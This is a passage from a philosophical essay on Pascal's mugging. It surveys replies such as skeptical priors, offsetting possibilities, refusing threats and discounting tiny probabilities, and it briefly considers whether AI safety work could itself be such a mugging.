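Her choice can then change each hypothesis's contribution by at most its original weight, apart from a constant factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This limit applies to intense happiness as well as large populations, and it does not depend on arguments about people, days or computer time.

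Lowering the prior probability of large payoffs also makes an agent's beliefs depend on her values. Suppose a doctor and a bookmaker read the same trials of a vaccine that might save a million lives. The doctor values each life at 1 util and the bookmaker doesn't care. The doctor's prior for the vaccine's success is about a million times lower, so the same data might convince the bookmaker that it works and leave the doctor in doubt.

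Even the unit of utility affects the result. The formula divides by 366 if the agent measures $s(h)$ as 365 happy days, but by 2 if she measures it as one happy year. The choice of unit is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect what she believes about the world.

A defense of the "dogmatic" solution on the Effective Altruism Forum openly acknowledges that its prior exists to prevent reckless decisions. It proposes that prior probability should fall in proportion to the size of an effect, and that infinite effects should get zero. The author makes this a starting assumption, whereas Karnofsky tries to derive it from life experience. An agent with this prior can still vote in a close election among $N$ people, since she has good evidence that her vote has roughly a $1/N$ chance of changing the result for all of them. But she no longer accepts that she must act on an enormous payoff because she can't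 rule it out.

The obvious complaint is that she has fitted her beliefs to the decisions she wanted. In the comments on Yudkowsky's original post, one reader argued that if the mugger can make up the number 3^^^^3, his victim can make up the probability 1/3^^^^3. Another answered that anyone free to choose probabilities might as well set the probability of being God to one. Kaas likewise argues that a probability has to come from a model of the world.

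The dogmatist replies that Occam's razor also rests on its usefulness. But a preference for simple laws helps both the doctor and the bookmaker predict what will happen, while a prior against high stakes improves nobody's predictions and leads them to different conclusions about the vaccine.

The Forum post gives a further answer that draws on the statistician Leonard Savage. On this view, probabilities have little meaning apart from choices. To think $A$ more likely than $B$ is to prefer a prize that is paid if $A$ occurs to the same prize paid if $B$ occurs. Assigning zero probability to a scenario then just describes how the agent will act.

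This interpretation can be used to test whether someone has the dogmatic prior. Suppose the mugger promises to save $10^{4{,}000}$ people, and the victim can choose between two bets for the same small prize. She wins the first if the mugger is telling the truth, and the second if she correctly predicts the next 13,000 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{3{,}913}$. If her credence in the promise is below 1 in $10^{4{,}000}$, she must choose the coin. Many people who would never pay the mugger might still prefer to bet on him, and by Savage's standard their credence in his promise is higher than the dogmatic prior allows.

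The dogmatic prior also doesn't help when the probabilities are known. If Pascal could be sure that a machine had a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of giving him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, a skeptical prior would have nothing to lower, and under expected utility theory he should give up one happy day to use the machine. The Forum author accepts this and calls the proposal a loophole that avoids most reckless choices in practice. Like the dogmatic prior, the other priors in this section leave fanaticism in place as a rule for choosing.

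### Which sums converge

Stopping the mugger is easier than making every expectation finite. For an agent who counts happy lives or days, the table distinguishes between how much difference a choice makes and the total utility of the world.

| Change to the prior | Can the mugger win by raising his offer? | Expected difference between two acts | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by $N$, without a complexity weight | No, but one life for five dollars may already be enough | Infinite | Infinite |
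| Leverage penalty with a complexity weight | Only by offering intensity | Finite if she counts only what her own act causes | Infinite |
| Karnofsky's normal prior | No | Finite | Not covered |
| Dividing by running time | Only if utility can outgrow running time | Finite on the same condition | Finite on the same condition |
| Dividing by the stakes of the choice | No | Finite | Infinite |

The totals in the second and last rows are infinite because of programs that run our whole world an enormous number of times. Nobody has special leverage in such programs, and they needn't raise the stakes of any one person's act, so neither penalty reduces their weight. All acts therefore still tie for an agent who ranks them by total expected utility. She has to compare acts by their average difference in utility instead. That method failed earlier because a tiny change in the chance of a St. Petersburg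 game could make the difference infinite, but the two penalties prevent this. Dividing by the largest absolute utility in each hypothesis, instead of by the stakes of the choice, would make the totals finite as well.

Yudkowsky wanted the leverage penalty to make the total converge too. He imagined that each possible universe has an amount of reality set by its complexity and divided among the events in it. In a universe with 3^^^3 events, each would be only 1/3^^^3 as real as the whole universe. He called this quantity "magical reality fluid" to show how confused he was about it. With this assumption, the sum does converge, but only because a universe of 3^^^3 happy people counts for no more than a universe with one. That looks more like a limit on utility than a discovery about probability.

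All the finite results depend on complete confidence in the new prior. Kaas notes that someone who accepts Hanson's reasoning but gives some probability to its being wrong is vulnerable to the mugging again. If she keeps even a billionth of her credence for the universal prior without the penalty, a billionth of a divergent sum still diverges. Yudkowsky's answer to a related challenge doesn't solve this problem. His mugger asks whether she could make 3^^^3 equally confident statements and be wrong only once. She couldn't, but Yudkowsky replies that a general tendency to make mistakes can't raise the probability of every strange hypothesis, because the total would exceed 1. That is correct, but setting aside a billionth for a second prior keeps the total at 1. To escape the mugging, she needs a reason not to average over her doubts about the right prior as she does over her doubts about the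 world.

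## Setting the offer against opposite possibilities

Bostrom's mugger tells Pascal what may happen if he pays, but not what may happen if he refuses. Some other being might reward him for refusing. If that reward is as large and as likely as the mugger's, the two cancel, and Pascal only has to consider the loss of his wallet. This reply does not require a special prior or a limit on utility.

Let $p$ be Pascal's credence that he will get $N$ utils if he pays, and let $r$ be his credence that he will get $N$ utils if he refuses. Paying costs 1 util, so it is better only if

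$$N(p - r) > 1.$$

The mugger's arithmetic sets $r$ to zero. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post pointed out that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause endless suffering outside our simulation. Nobody avoids typing them, because it is just as easy to imagine that they prevent suffering. The Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls this the "naming game", in which whoever names one improbable claim with enormous stakes can almost always name more.

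### Many gods

The reply is modeled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* adds to Pascal's calculation a god who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam then both have infinite expected utility, but unbelief does not. So the skeptic adds a third god, who saves only unbelievers, and all three options tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the extra source of reward could instead be a machine that gives infinite pleasure to everyone, whatever they believe.

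Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the objection, because any positive probability for the skeptic's god is enough, but he thinks it fails. A lottery ticket with a 999,999 in a million chance of winning infinite happiness is obviously better than one with a one in a million chance, although both have infinite expected utility. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, use a similar example to argue that probabilities must still matter when rewards are infinite.

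Duncan therefore replaces the infinite reward with an arbitrarily large finite number $H$. If $p_c$ is the probability of the Christian god and $p_s$ that of the skeptic's god, Christian belief is better than unbelief only if

$$p_c - p_s > \frac{f}{H},$$

where $f$ stands for the ordinary worldly gains and losses. Since $f/H$ is practically zero, the more probable god wins. Duncan's modest version of the objection is that a responsible thinker has no grounds for ranking the Christian god above the skeptic's. This takes some argument. The New Testament speaks for one god and no scripture speaks for the other, so he has to question its reliability as testimony.

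Only the modest version is available against the mugger, whose reward is finite.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan set the offer against opposite possibilities in the last part of their dialogue. Pascal has run out of formulas he can defend and is about to hand over his money when a Stranger asks how he knows that the mugger's associates are on the mugger's side. The Stranger suggests that one of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been insisting that Pascal may not give zero probability to anything possible. Asked for the odds of everything good that might follow a refusal, the mugger protests that there are too many possibilities to think of.

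Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger has made only one side of the choice salient. A possibility is "decision-theoretically salient" once the agent has included it in her calculation, either individually or as part of a series covered by a formula. She may discount a newly salient possibility if she finds one on the other side that she had left out, with the same probability and value. If the mugger gives her a series of possibilities, she needs a second series that matches it one to one.

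Pascal first suggests that every scenario that breaks the laws of nature has the same minimum probability. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios are combinations of others and must be less likely. The Stranger agrees, but says that matching pairs are enough. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal gives it up, or fly into Pascal's sink if he keeps it. As far as Pascal can tell, these are equally likely, so neither affects his decision.

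The rule doesn't let Pascal ignore small probabilities in general. An unnecessary drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so he should count the risk. The mugger then tries dividing a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on, each of which is very improbable. But stepping back makes every one of them less likely, and no opposite possibility offsets that benefit, so Pascal steps back. Hiller and Hasan think that some of the small risks to future people in Balfour's version of the mugging have matching opposites, though they don't say which.

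They also consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg paradox. A casino has to provide a coin and show that it has money, and the player can lose because of the coin or because the casino doesn't pay. The mugger provides nothing, and the only risk is that he won't deliver, which Pascal's credence already accounts for. His offer is also "ever-present", since anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is the mugger, with an offer he hasn't mentioned. The contrast with a casino is fair, but a simulator who secretly settles our payoff with a St. Petersburg game doesn't need a visible coin or funds either, and nobody can walk away from his game.

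By the end, their Pascal wants to try the same reply on the St. Petersburg game. He says that after fifty heads in a row he would suspect that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation, and that he might be just as likely to get the prize however the coin landed. That is a good reason to doubt a real casino's odds, but it doesn't help someone who accepts those odds.

### How exact the match must be

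Suppose that $10^{30}$ utils are at stake and that $p$ is larger than $r$ by $10^{-20}$. Then

$$10^{30} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{10} \text{ utils}$$

are left over, and Pascal should pay. To keep his wallet, he needs a difference of no more than $10^{-30}$.

Whether this is realistic depends on the size of the offer. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's credence was $10^{-16}$ and the reward was $10^{18}$ utils, so $r$ only has to come within 1 percent of $p$, which is not absurd. If he keeps the same credence when the mugger offers $10^{30}$ utils, $r$ and $p$ have to agree to one part in $10^{14}$, and for $10^{100}$ utils, to one part in $10^{84}$. The mugger can defeat any approximate match by raising his offer, unless Pascal's credences fall fast enough as the offer grows.

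A mismatch doesn't necessarily favor the mugger. If $r$ is larger by $10^{-20}$, refusing is better by $10^{10}$ utils. But what Pascal should do then depends on a difference that nobody could estimate.

Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal doesn't have to estimate it. One possibility may be more likely than the other in some objective sense, but he has no reason to expect more from one than from the other. Credences can be equal for this reason, as when most people give exactly one half to heads on a coin they have never seen. But if the coin is slightly bent and they can't tell which side the bend favors, "about one half" is still sensible, while "one half to fourteen decimal places" is much harder to defend.

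An agent who uses the universal prior has even less reason to expect an exact match. Description lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the weights of two opposite hypotheses are either equal or differ by a factor of at least two. Some pairs will match, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the totals for the two sides were exactly equal.

### The mugger's words as evidence

Even if the opposite possibilities cancelled out before the mugger spoke, they might not afterward. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers two hypotheses, that the mugger will save 3^^^3 people if he gets the money and that he will kill them. The mugger might be a little more likely to say "save" if he will save them. With so many lives at stake, any noticeable difference in probability would be enough to decide whether to pay him.

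One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* replied that the offer also draws attention to rival hypotheses, such as that the mugger is an evil tempter. The commenter saw no reason to think the offer favored one hypothesis enough to matter. That may be right for modest stakes, but with 3^^^3 lives at stake, the evidence would have to be almost perfectly neutral for the difference not to matter.

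Hiller and Hasan reply that a man with transdimensional powers would hardly bother to mug anyone, and conclude that handing over the wallet is no more likely to bring Pascal bliss than keeping it. The argument works best if the reward for refusing comes from someone other than the mugger. Suppose the mugger is an ordinary swindler, and a hidden benefactor rewards people who resist swindlers. Swindlers make such offers more readily than real Operators do, so the offer is stronger evidence for this possibility than for the possibility that the mugger is an Operator.

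This favors refusing, but the two possibilities still don't cancel. If Pascal ends up with a credence of $10^{-16}$ in the benefactor and $10^{-19}$ in the Operator, and both would give him $10^{18}$ happy days, refusing is worth about 100 utils more than paying, even before he counts the wallet. An expected utility maximizer would then seek out muggers in order to refuse them.

The Stranger admits that if the two sides really are unequal, "then maybe he should take your offer." So evidence could still change Pascal's mind. A mugger who tore open the sky could probably persuade him, which seems right.

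### Matching infinite series

Matching also gives the wrong answer when the sums are infinite. Suppose paying and refusing each give Pascal an endless series of remote chances, each worth 1 util in expectation. The two series match one to one, so he ignores them. Now suppose refusing also leaves him free to rescue a drowning child, which adds 20,000 utils. He can treat these as 20,000 more terms of 1 util each and put them at the front of the series for refusing. The two series still match one to one, so under this rule he would ignore the child's rescue as well.

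Hiller and Hasan could require him to match each possibility with its natural opposite, with the child's 20,000 utils left over. But he would need a reason to prefer that matching to all the others, much as someone valuing the Pasadena game needs a reason to add its terms in one particular order.

If an act's expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, they don't cancel, because infinity minus infinity is undefined, not zero. In an example from Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), one option carries a 9 percent chance of an infinite loss and a 1 percent chance of an infinite gain. The other reverses these two chances, and both yield 9 units otherwise. Neither option has a defined expectation, but the second is plainly better, and it stochastically dominates the first. Treating the infinities as canceling would make the options equal.

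### A policy of refusing threats

The replies so far treat the mugger's behavior as fixed, but muggers choose their victims, and an agent known to pay will attract more muggers. One commenter on Yudkowsky's original post said that if tiny chances of huge harms governed his decisions, anyone could "yank my chain" by asserting a large enough number. Another thought that a habit of paying would interfere with the response to a real threat. For example, an agent who had given her last five dollars to a liar could not pay a mugger whose threat was real.

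A policy of never giving in to threats works by removing the reason to make them. The LessWrong post *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal’s wager* applies this to religion. It recommends responding to a god who offers heaven and ignoring one who threatens hell, because a god who can foresee that people will ignore the threat gains nothing by making it.

The case for the policy still depends on tiny probabilities. Suppose there is a $10^{-20}$ chance that beings with the stranger's powers exist. If they do, and the victim is known to pay, a thousand of them threaten her, and ten take the money and kill 3^^^^3 people anyway. If she is known to refuse, only one threatens her, and it carries out the threat. Refusing therefore prevents nine massacres, which makes it far better even after multiplying by $10^{-20}$. But if twenty of them would threaten her regardless, out of spite or as an experiment, and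 carry out their threats when she refused, she should pay. The policy gives her a reason to think that the larger of two tiny probabilities favors refusal. That reason is sensible for human blackmailers, but she knows nothing about these beings and can only guess how they would behave.

The five dollars hardly matter here. The nuisance of a thousand false threats could never justify ignoring a real one unless the false threats affected the number of real massacres.

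### Why the policy fails against a gift

Bostrom's mugger offers a reward and threatens nobody. If Pascal is known to refuse all such offers, swindlers will leave him alone, but so will any honest Operator, and he will miss out on the reward.

If Pascal is known to pay, swindlers will seek him out. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* put the chance of an honest mugger at one in a quadrillion for each ten dollars, and calculated that someone with all the money in the world would still have a 94 percent chance of going broke before meeting one. Even so, paying has the higher expected utility. The calculation implies about 61 trillion payments, so if each payment loses him 1 util, he loses at most 61 trillion utils. The remaining 6 percent chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is worth about 60 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times as much. This gap can grow without limit,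 because the mugger can always promise more and Pascal can't lose more than he has.

It can also be hard to tell a trade from extortion. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger offers to save people in his simulations from dying. This is a trade if they were dying anyway, but extortion if he put them in danger so that he could sell their rescue. A commenter on the post about extortion suggested that an extorter makes refusal worse for the victim than if he had done nothing. A customer who threatens to break a seller's legs does this, but one who walks away from a market stall to get a better price doesn't. The test is reasonable, but the victim can't apply it without knowing whether the stranger, in another universe, put those people in danger.

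Some of the worlds that make expected utility diverge contain no mugger. A simulator who never speaks to anyone makes no threats, so a policy of refusing threats can't deter him.

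## Ignoring small or far-fetched possibilities

Pascal could ignore both the silent simulator and the talking mugger. He would keep his credences but leave very improbable outcomes out of his calculation. Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended this for his own game in 1714, when he wrote that cases with a very small probability should count as having zero probability.

Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting. The agent sets every probability below some threshold to zero, however much is at stake, and then maximizes expected utility using the remaining probabilities. In 2014, Nicholas Smith made the weaker claim that a rational agent may ignore tiny probabilities but doesn't have to.

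### How the threshold works

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100 million. Pascal's credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion is far below it, so paying the mugger is worth minus 1 util whatever the mugger promises. In the St. Petersburg game, the first 26 prizes have probabilities above the threshold and add 1 util each. We ignore the rest, so the game is worth about 26 utils. Lowering the threshold to 1 in a quadrillion raises this only to 49.

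The rule also prevents divergence in general. At most 100 million mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of at least 1 in 100 million, so the sum always has finitely many terms.

Monton's main argument is that people who maximize expected utility in such cases will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) gives an example in which Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin every fifty years. Heads would create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros), and tails means fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. Over a billion years Satan makes 20 million offers, and the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. The promised payoff is so large that Pascal accepts every time. The result is almost certainly a billion years of torture,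 which counts against the common defense that maximizing expected utility works out best in the long run.

The LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring a probability if an agent who bet on it repeatedly over a lifetime could expect fewer than one success. For example, someone who took a bet with a $10^{-21}$ chance of success every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion bets and would almost certainly never win. This threshold is much too high. As one commenter pointed out, it would rule out seat belts and fire insurance. The same commenter proposed an "Inverse Lottery" in which 9,999 people each receive a dollar and one person has to pay 20,000 dollars. People who ignored the risk would enter, and the organizer would make 10,001 dollars.

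*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people routinely guard against risks of about one in a million, such as the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive. The threshold for ignoring a possibility should therefore be lower than that, though any exact figure looks arbitrary.

### Splitting outcomes and adding up risks

Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024), describes a man who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One house in 10,000 like his has asbestos in the walls, which is blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. Both kinds are equally harmful. Suppose he ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 15,000. He has to consider asbestos dust if he lists it as one outcome, but he can ignore it if he lists blue and brown dust separately, because each has a probability of 1 in 20,000.

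Always using the most detailed description makes the problem worse. The drill might release any of millions of slightly different mixtures of dust, each with a probability below the threshold, so under the rule he would ignore every outcome. He could instead ignore only outcomes that are improbable compared with the most likely one, but then he would ignore nothing if he divided the possibilities into equally probable pieces.

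*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a defense of discounting on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests combining outcomes until each group's probability reaches the threshold, but then identifies a problem with this. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and a gamble pays 10 million utils with probability 1 in 1.5 million, 1 util with the same probability, and otherwise nothing. The agent would ignore the large prize on its own. Grouped together, the two prizes have a probability of about 1.3 in a million and average about 5 million utils, so the gamble is worth nearly 7 utils and beats a sure gain of 1.

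The author proposes grouping only prizes of similar size, say within a factor of ten. This fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the one before. No two prizes can be grouped, so the agent ignores them all. The author concedes this failure but doubts that any theory gives a sensible answer in this case.

Risks can also build up over time. Kaczmarek cites Yoaav Isaacs's 2016 objection that people who neglect small probabilities will accept enormous risks for almost no reward. For example, an agent who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million would press a button that plays a pleasant chime but has a 1 in a billion chance of killing her. If she presses it once a second, she has about a 63 percent chance of dying within 32 years.

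Monton answers that she should judge repeated choices together. Each mile without a seat belt adds a risk of about 1 in 500 million, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, so she should wear one. This is sensible, and it still lets Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet. Even if he met a new mugger every day for 80 years, the chance that at least one was honest would be only about 3 in a trillion.

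### Dominance and money pumps

An agent who ignores an outcome also ignores how bad it is. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that such an agent will be indifferent between risking a bad outcome and running the same risk of a much worse one. The agent may therefore choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, which violates dominance.

The blog post *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* notes that dominance still fails in more complicated cases even if the agent uses the ignored outcomes to break ties. Suppose the threshold is again 1 in 15,000, and two events each have a probability of 1 in 20,000. Ticket A pays 1,001 dollars if the first happens and 1,002 if the second does. Ticket B pays 1,000 dollars in either case. Ticket A's prizes are separate outcomes, so the agent ignores both, but ticket B's single prize has a probability of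 1 in 10,000 and is worth 10 cents to her. The tickets are therefore not tied, and she prefers B even though A pays more whichever event happens.

She could ignore improbable events instead of improbable prizes. She then has to decide which events to treat as one. It seems natural to combine events when the difference between them doesn't affect the outcome of either option she is comparing. The table shows how this can go wrong.

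| Option | First event (1 in 20,000) | Second event (1 in 20,000) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket B | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars | Lose 1 cent |
| Ticket C | 1 dollar | 2 dollars | Lose half a cent |

When she compares ticket B with buying nothing, the two events have the same results, so she treats them as one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and prefers the ticket. When she compares B with C, the events have different results, so she ignores both and prefers C because it costs less. When she compares C with buying nothing, she ignores both events again and prefers to buy nothing. Her preferences form a cycle, and a trader could charge her a little for each exchange.

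Pietro Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that the problem is general. Some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, and nobody should ignore all of those outcomes, so the discounter needs a way to decide which ones to keep. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical choices, as grouping unequal prizes did, or to circular preferences.

A more careful version, tail discounting, ranks a gamble's outcomes from best to worst and removes a thin slice of probability from each end. Splitting an outcome no longer matters, and ticket A beats ticket B. But Cibinel argues that tail discounting faces the same dilemma, and it could also fail against the mugger. Suppose Pascal already has a one-in-a-million chance of a heaven worth $10^{20}$ utils. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, the slice removed from the top comes entirely out of his chance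 of heaven. The mugger's $10^{18}$ utils rank below heaven, so they count in full and Pascal pays the mugger.

Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that discounting also violates Independence. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer any given chance of X to the same chance of Y, all else being equal. If she violates it, a trader can exploit her over time.

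For example, suppose the threshold is again 1 in 100 million. A woman who values every dollar equally has signed a contract that requires her, if she is selected in a draw, to pay 100 dollars for a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. Her chance of being selected is 1 in 1,000. Before the draw, her chance of winning is therefore 1 in a billion, which she ignores. That leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100 dollars, an expected loss of 10 cents, so she pays 5 cents to cancel the contract. If she is then selected, the ticket's one-in-a-million chance is above the threshold, and she pays another 5 cents to restore the contract. Whatever happens, she ends up at least 5 cents worse off than if she had kept the contract.

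She could avoid this by foreseeing that she would want the contract back, or by sticking to the plan she made before the draw. But if she plans early enough, almost everything looks improbable. If she planned her whole life at 18, she would ignore opportunities that depend on a long series of coincidences, and then have to turn them down when they arrived. Kosonen considers several such policies and still calls this kind of money pump a difficult challenge for discounting. Even so, losing a few cents to a trader is less embarrassing than paying every mugger who promises a large enough payoff.

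### Mugger and Moonshot

Kaczmarek thinks the threshold rule ignores the wrong possibilities. In his case *Mugger*, a man asks for pocket change to save a quadrillion people with a spell. In *Moonshot*, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. For the same pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the man but accept the warlord's offer, and he expects many readers to agree.

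A probability threshold can't explain why we would ignore interdimensional magic but not snow in Los Angeles if both are equally unlikely. Kaczmarek argues that only the snow fits our understanding of the world. His first proposal is to measure how far each possibility is from the agent's model of the world and ignore the distant ones.

This causes a problem when she is unsure which model is right. In one of his examples, she has 49 percent credence in each of two models and 2 percent in a third, and each model supports a different event. The third event is a moderate distance from the first two models, while each of the other events is very far from the models that don't support it. The average distances are about 98 for the third event and 102 for the others. With a cutoff of 100, she may therefore treat the third event as certain, although she gives its model a credence of only 2 percent.

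Kaczmarek therefore reintroduces probability, calling an outcome outlandish if it occurs only in models that together get a tiny share of the agent's credence. The agent may ignore outlandish outcomes, but not rare outcomes of models she takes seriously. Because the models' credences are added together, she can't make a serious possibility negligible by splitting it into many unlikely models.

Kaczmarek admits that making it optional to ignore far-fetched possibilities creates a problem. Suppose two outlandish bets are equally likely to win, but one has twice the reward. An agent who is allowed to ignore each possibility separately could ignore the larger reward but not the smaller one, and so choose the worse bet. Requiring her to ignore both would prevent this, but Kaczmarek is inclined to let people take chances on far-fetched possibilities.

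### Needing a special explanation

Martin Smith's alternative to the threshold starts from a different pair of cases. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, despite a slight risk of killing someone on the way. The same people would refuse to get the painkillers by holding a lottery in which an innocent person dies if the one marked ticket is drawn, however many blank tickets there were. With enough blank tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill someone than the drive is.

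Smith proposes that the drive is different because a death on the way would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes. Drawing the marked ticket would need none, since some ticket has to come up. He gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, from 0 upward, according to how much explanation it would need on the agent's evidence. She may ignore anything above some degree, and then weighs the rest by probability as usual. The degrees obey the rule

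$$ab(X \text{ or } Y) = \min\{ab(X),\,ab(Y)\}.$$

"Blue or brown asbestos" is therefore exactly as abnormal as the more normal of the two. If the man with the drill has to consider asbestos at all, he has to consider at least one kind, so he can't ignore the danger completely by splitting it into kinds.

The same formula causes trouble when risks add up. In one of Smith's examples, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will collapse if any of them fails. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing, the roof has an 18 percent chance of collapsing. But if each support's failure would be highly abnormal, so would the collapse, and a prospective tenant could ignore it. Smith leaves this problem open.

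Both rules let Pascal ignore a man who claims magical powers, but neither helps with a genuine St. Petersburg game. A long run of tails fits the ordinary model of a coin, so every prize counts and the expected utility is infinite again. This problem may be unavoidable for any rule that avoids the death lottery, because a rule that never ignores the chance of drawing the marked ticket also can't ignore the chance that the game reaches a hundredth toss.

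Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) aims to handle both the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging by giving probability 1 to whatever the agent knows. If she knows that the coin won't land tails a thousand times in a row, the prizes that require such a run get probability 0. If Pascal knows that the mugger is lying, he keeps his wallet.

If Pascal assigns probability 1 to the claim that the mugger is lying, he should accept a bet that pays him a penny if the claim is true and kills a billion people if it is false. He might answer that he no longer knows the mugger is lying when so much is at stake. But then the mugger could take away Pascal's knowledge by making a larger promise.

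### Dogmatism about decisions

Pascal can also ignore the mugger's promise if his prior gives it almost no probability. Rules for ignoring small or far-fetched possibilities may seem just as dogmatic as such a prior, except that the dogmatism is in how he decides instead of what he believes.

With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, Pascal needs evidence that favors the mugger by 100 million to 1, or about 27 bits, before he has to take the offer into account. A promise of 3^^^3 days requires no more evidence than this if he began with the same credence in it, so seeing a hole in the sky might well persuade him. His values also do not distort his beliefs. A doctor and a bookmaker with different values can agree on how likely a vaccine is to work, even if one of them ignores that possibility when deciding what to do.

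The threshold is still arbitrary. Pascal won't give up a penny for any reward whose probability is just below it, but he might give up everything he owns for one whose probability is just above it. Monton suggests a discount that grows smoothly as probabilities approach the threshold. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* pointed out that when the stakes are large enough, smoothing only moves the jump. If a chance just above the threshold keeps even a billionth of its weight, a reward of $10^{40}$ utils will still outweigh everything else.

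Doubt about the discounting rule itself causes a further problem. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that averaging over moral theories, weighted by how much one believes each, inherits fanaticism from expected value theory. Someone who averaged over decision theories in the same way might give discounting 99 percent of her credence and expected utility 1 percent. If she measured both on a common scale, the mugger could offset the low weight on expected utility by increasing his offer a hundredfold.

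### Pascal buys a pint

The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* has no magical powers. In a pub, he tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will make Earth uninhabitable within two years. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and it is two pounds short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys the mugger a pint, the vaccine will be ready in time.

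Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If that part is true, he gives the rest of the story one in a million, so the whole story has a probability of one in a quadrillion. He also accepts that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, which comes to about ten quadrillion lives. The pint would therefore save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out before then anyway, but that still leaves a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days per life, that is 2,000 days (the dialogue mistakenly gives 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

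The mugger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes will be like this. If he drives to one grocery shop instead of another, he is slightly more likely to crash into a diplomat who is on the way to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally strange danger in going to the other shop, but the mugger answers that the two risks won't be exactly equal.

This case is a problem for Kaczmarek's rule. He argues that even a mugger who starts with an ordinary story will have to make it fantastic as he raises his offer, because, as we understand the world, there is a limit to what one person can do. But this mugger doesn't need to raise his offer, since ten quadrillion lives are already enough to justify a pint. Pascal might still find the secret organization and the brewery outlandish, but a road accident involving a diplomat is not, so he would have to consider the risk of nuclear war when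 planning his shopping.

Smith uses the grocery case in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* as one of the main reasons for ignoring abnormal outcomes. A trip to the shops that caused a nuclear war would need a great deal of explaining, so Pascal may ignore that possibility and choose the shop with better prices. Smith's rule seems to handle the pint case in the same way.

A probability threshold works only if Pascal applies it to the possibility that his pint makes the difference. His credence in the mugger's story is far below 1 in 100 million, but he thinks humanity has about a 1 percent chance of a long future whether he buys the pint or not. A rule that removes only improbable outcomes therefore keeps that future in the calculation. Buying the pint raises that future's probability by $10^{-17}$, and multiplying this by ten quadrillion lives gives the same tenth of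 a life. Tail discounting doesn't help either, because a 1 percent chance is much too large to fall within the slice it removes.

### The chance of making a difference

Some defenders of work to prevent an AI catastrophe argue that it can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the catastrophe is quite likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, answers that what matters is the probability that one's own act prevents the catastrophe.

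In Thornley's story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands on heads or to hell if it lands on tails. A stranger offers to make it land on heads in return for someone's wallet. The 50 percent chance of hell is no reason to pay if the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin. Thornley still thinks AI safety work has enough chance of making a difference, since most people are only a few personal connections away from the politicians and company heads who will make the important decisions. One commenter added that some of this work might make a catastrophe more likely, and Thornley agreed that people should count that chance too.

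Whether a contribution passes the test can also depend on whether donors judge it alone. Suppose that spending a trillion dollars would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that every dollar helps equally. A gift of 10 dollars then lowers the risk by 1 in 10 trillion, far below a threshold of 1 in 100 million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* would count the gift as part of the whole effort, just as a driver counts one mile as part of a lifetime of driving. A commenter objected that a driver's choice today affects her own later choices, whereas a donor has much less influence over what everyone else gives. But if all donors judged their gifts alone for this reason and gave nothing, the effort would never raise the trillion dollars.

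## Bounding utility, and what that costs

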